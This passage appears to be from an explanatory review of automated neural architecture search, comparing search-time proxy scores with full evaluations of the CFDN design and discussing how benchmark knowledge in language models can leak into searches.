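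Liu and colleagues ran a search with sixteen agents and scored each candidate by its average improvement across next-word prediction, common-sense questions and retrieval of facts hidden in a text. To save computation, they used small samples of questions. They also replaced the full retrieval test with a simpler one, in which the model receives the correct preceding words instead of generating the whole answer. The table shows how much the winning design, CFDN, improved on the starting design, GDN2.

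| Test | Common-sense accuracy | Retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| During the search, 150 million parameters | +0.15 points | +21.09 points |
| Full test, 150 million parameters | -0.31 points | +3.97 points |
| Full test, 1.3 billion parameters | +1.88 points | +0.43 points |

The retrieval gain in the full test is less than a fifth of the gain during the search. CFDN is still a real improvement at the larger size, where it beats all three baselines in every category, including retrieval from real documents, which the search never measured. In that category, it leads the best baseline by 0.24 points.

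A second search, scored only on next-word prediction, shows how a narrower score can mislead. It cut perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on one of its two texts to 46.4, against 52.3 for CFDN. But its winner answered 42.25% of the common-sense questions correctly, compared with 43.60% for GDN2, the design the search started from. Each result comes from one search, so some of the difference may be luck.

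In *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition*, Koo, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) choose which image-recognition designs to develop further partly by validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 and training time. Their best design reached 94.11% on CIFAR-10, and they then tried it on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. As with A²M, this tests whether a design is useful for other tasks, but not whether a trained network still works on foggy images.

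Language models also introduce a less visible leak. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model designs both the starting network and the search space, and a conventional search then picks from that space. ASI-Arch supplies its agents with notes on about 100 papers, and a language model traced roughly half of the system's design ideas to them. A model trained on papers about ImageNet-C may likewise favour designs that did well on that benchmark, even if the search uses only clean photographs. Human designers have the same knowledge, but it is easier to ask them about it. Researchers could largely avoid the problem by testing the final network on a kind of shift for which no results had been published when the language model's training ended.
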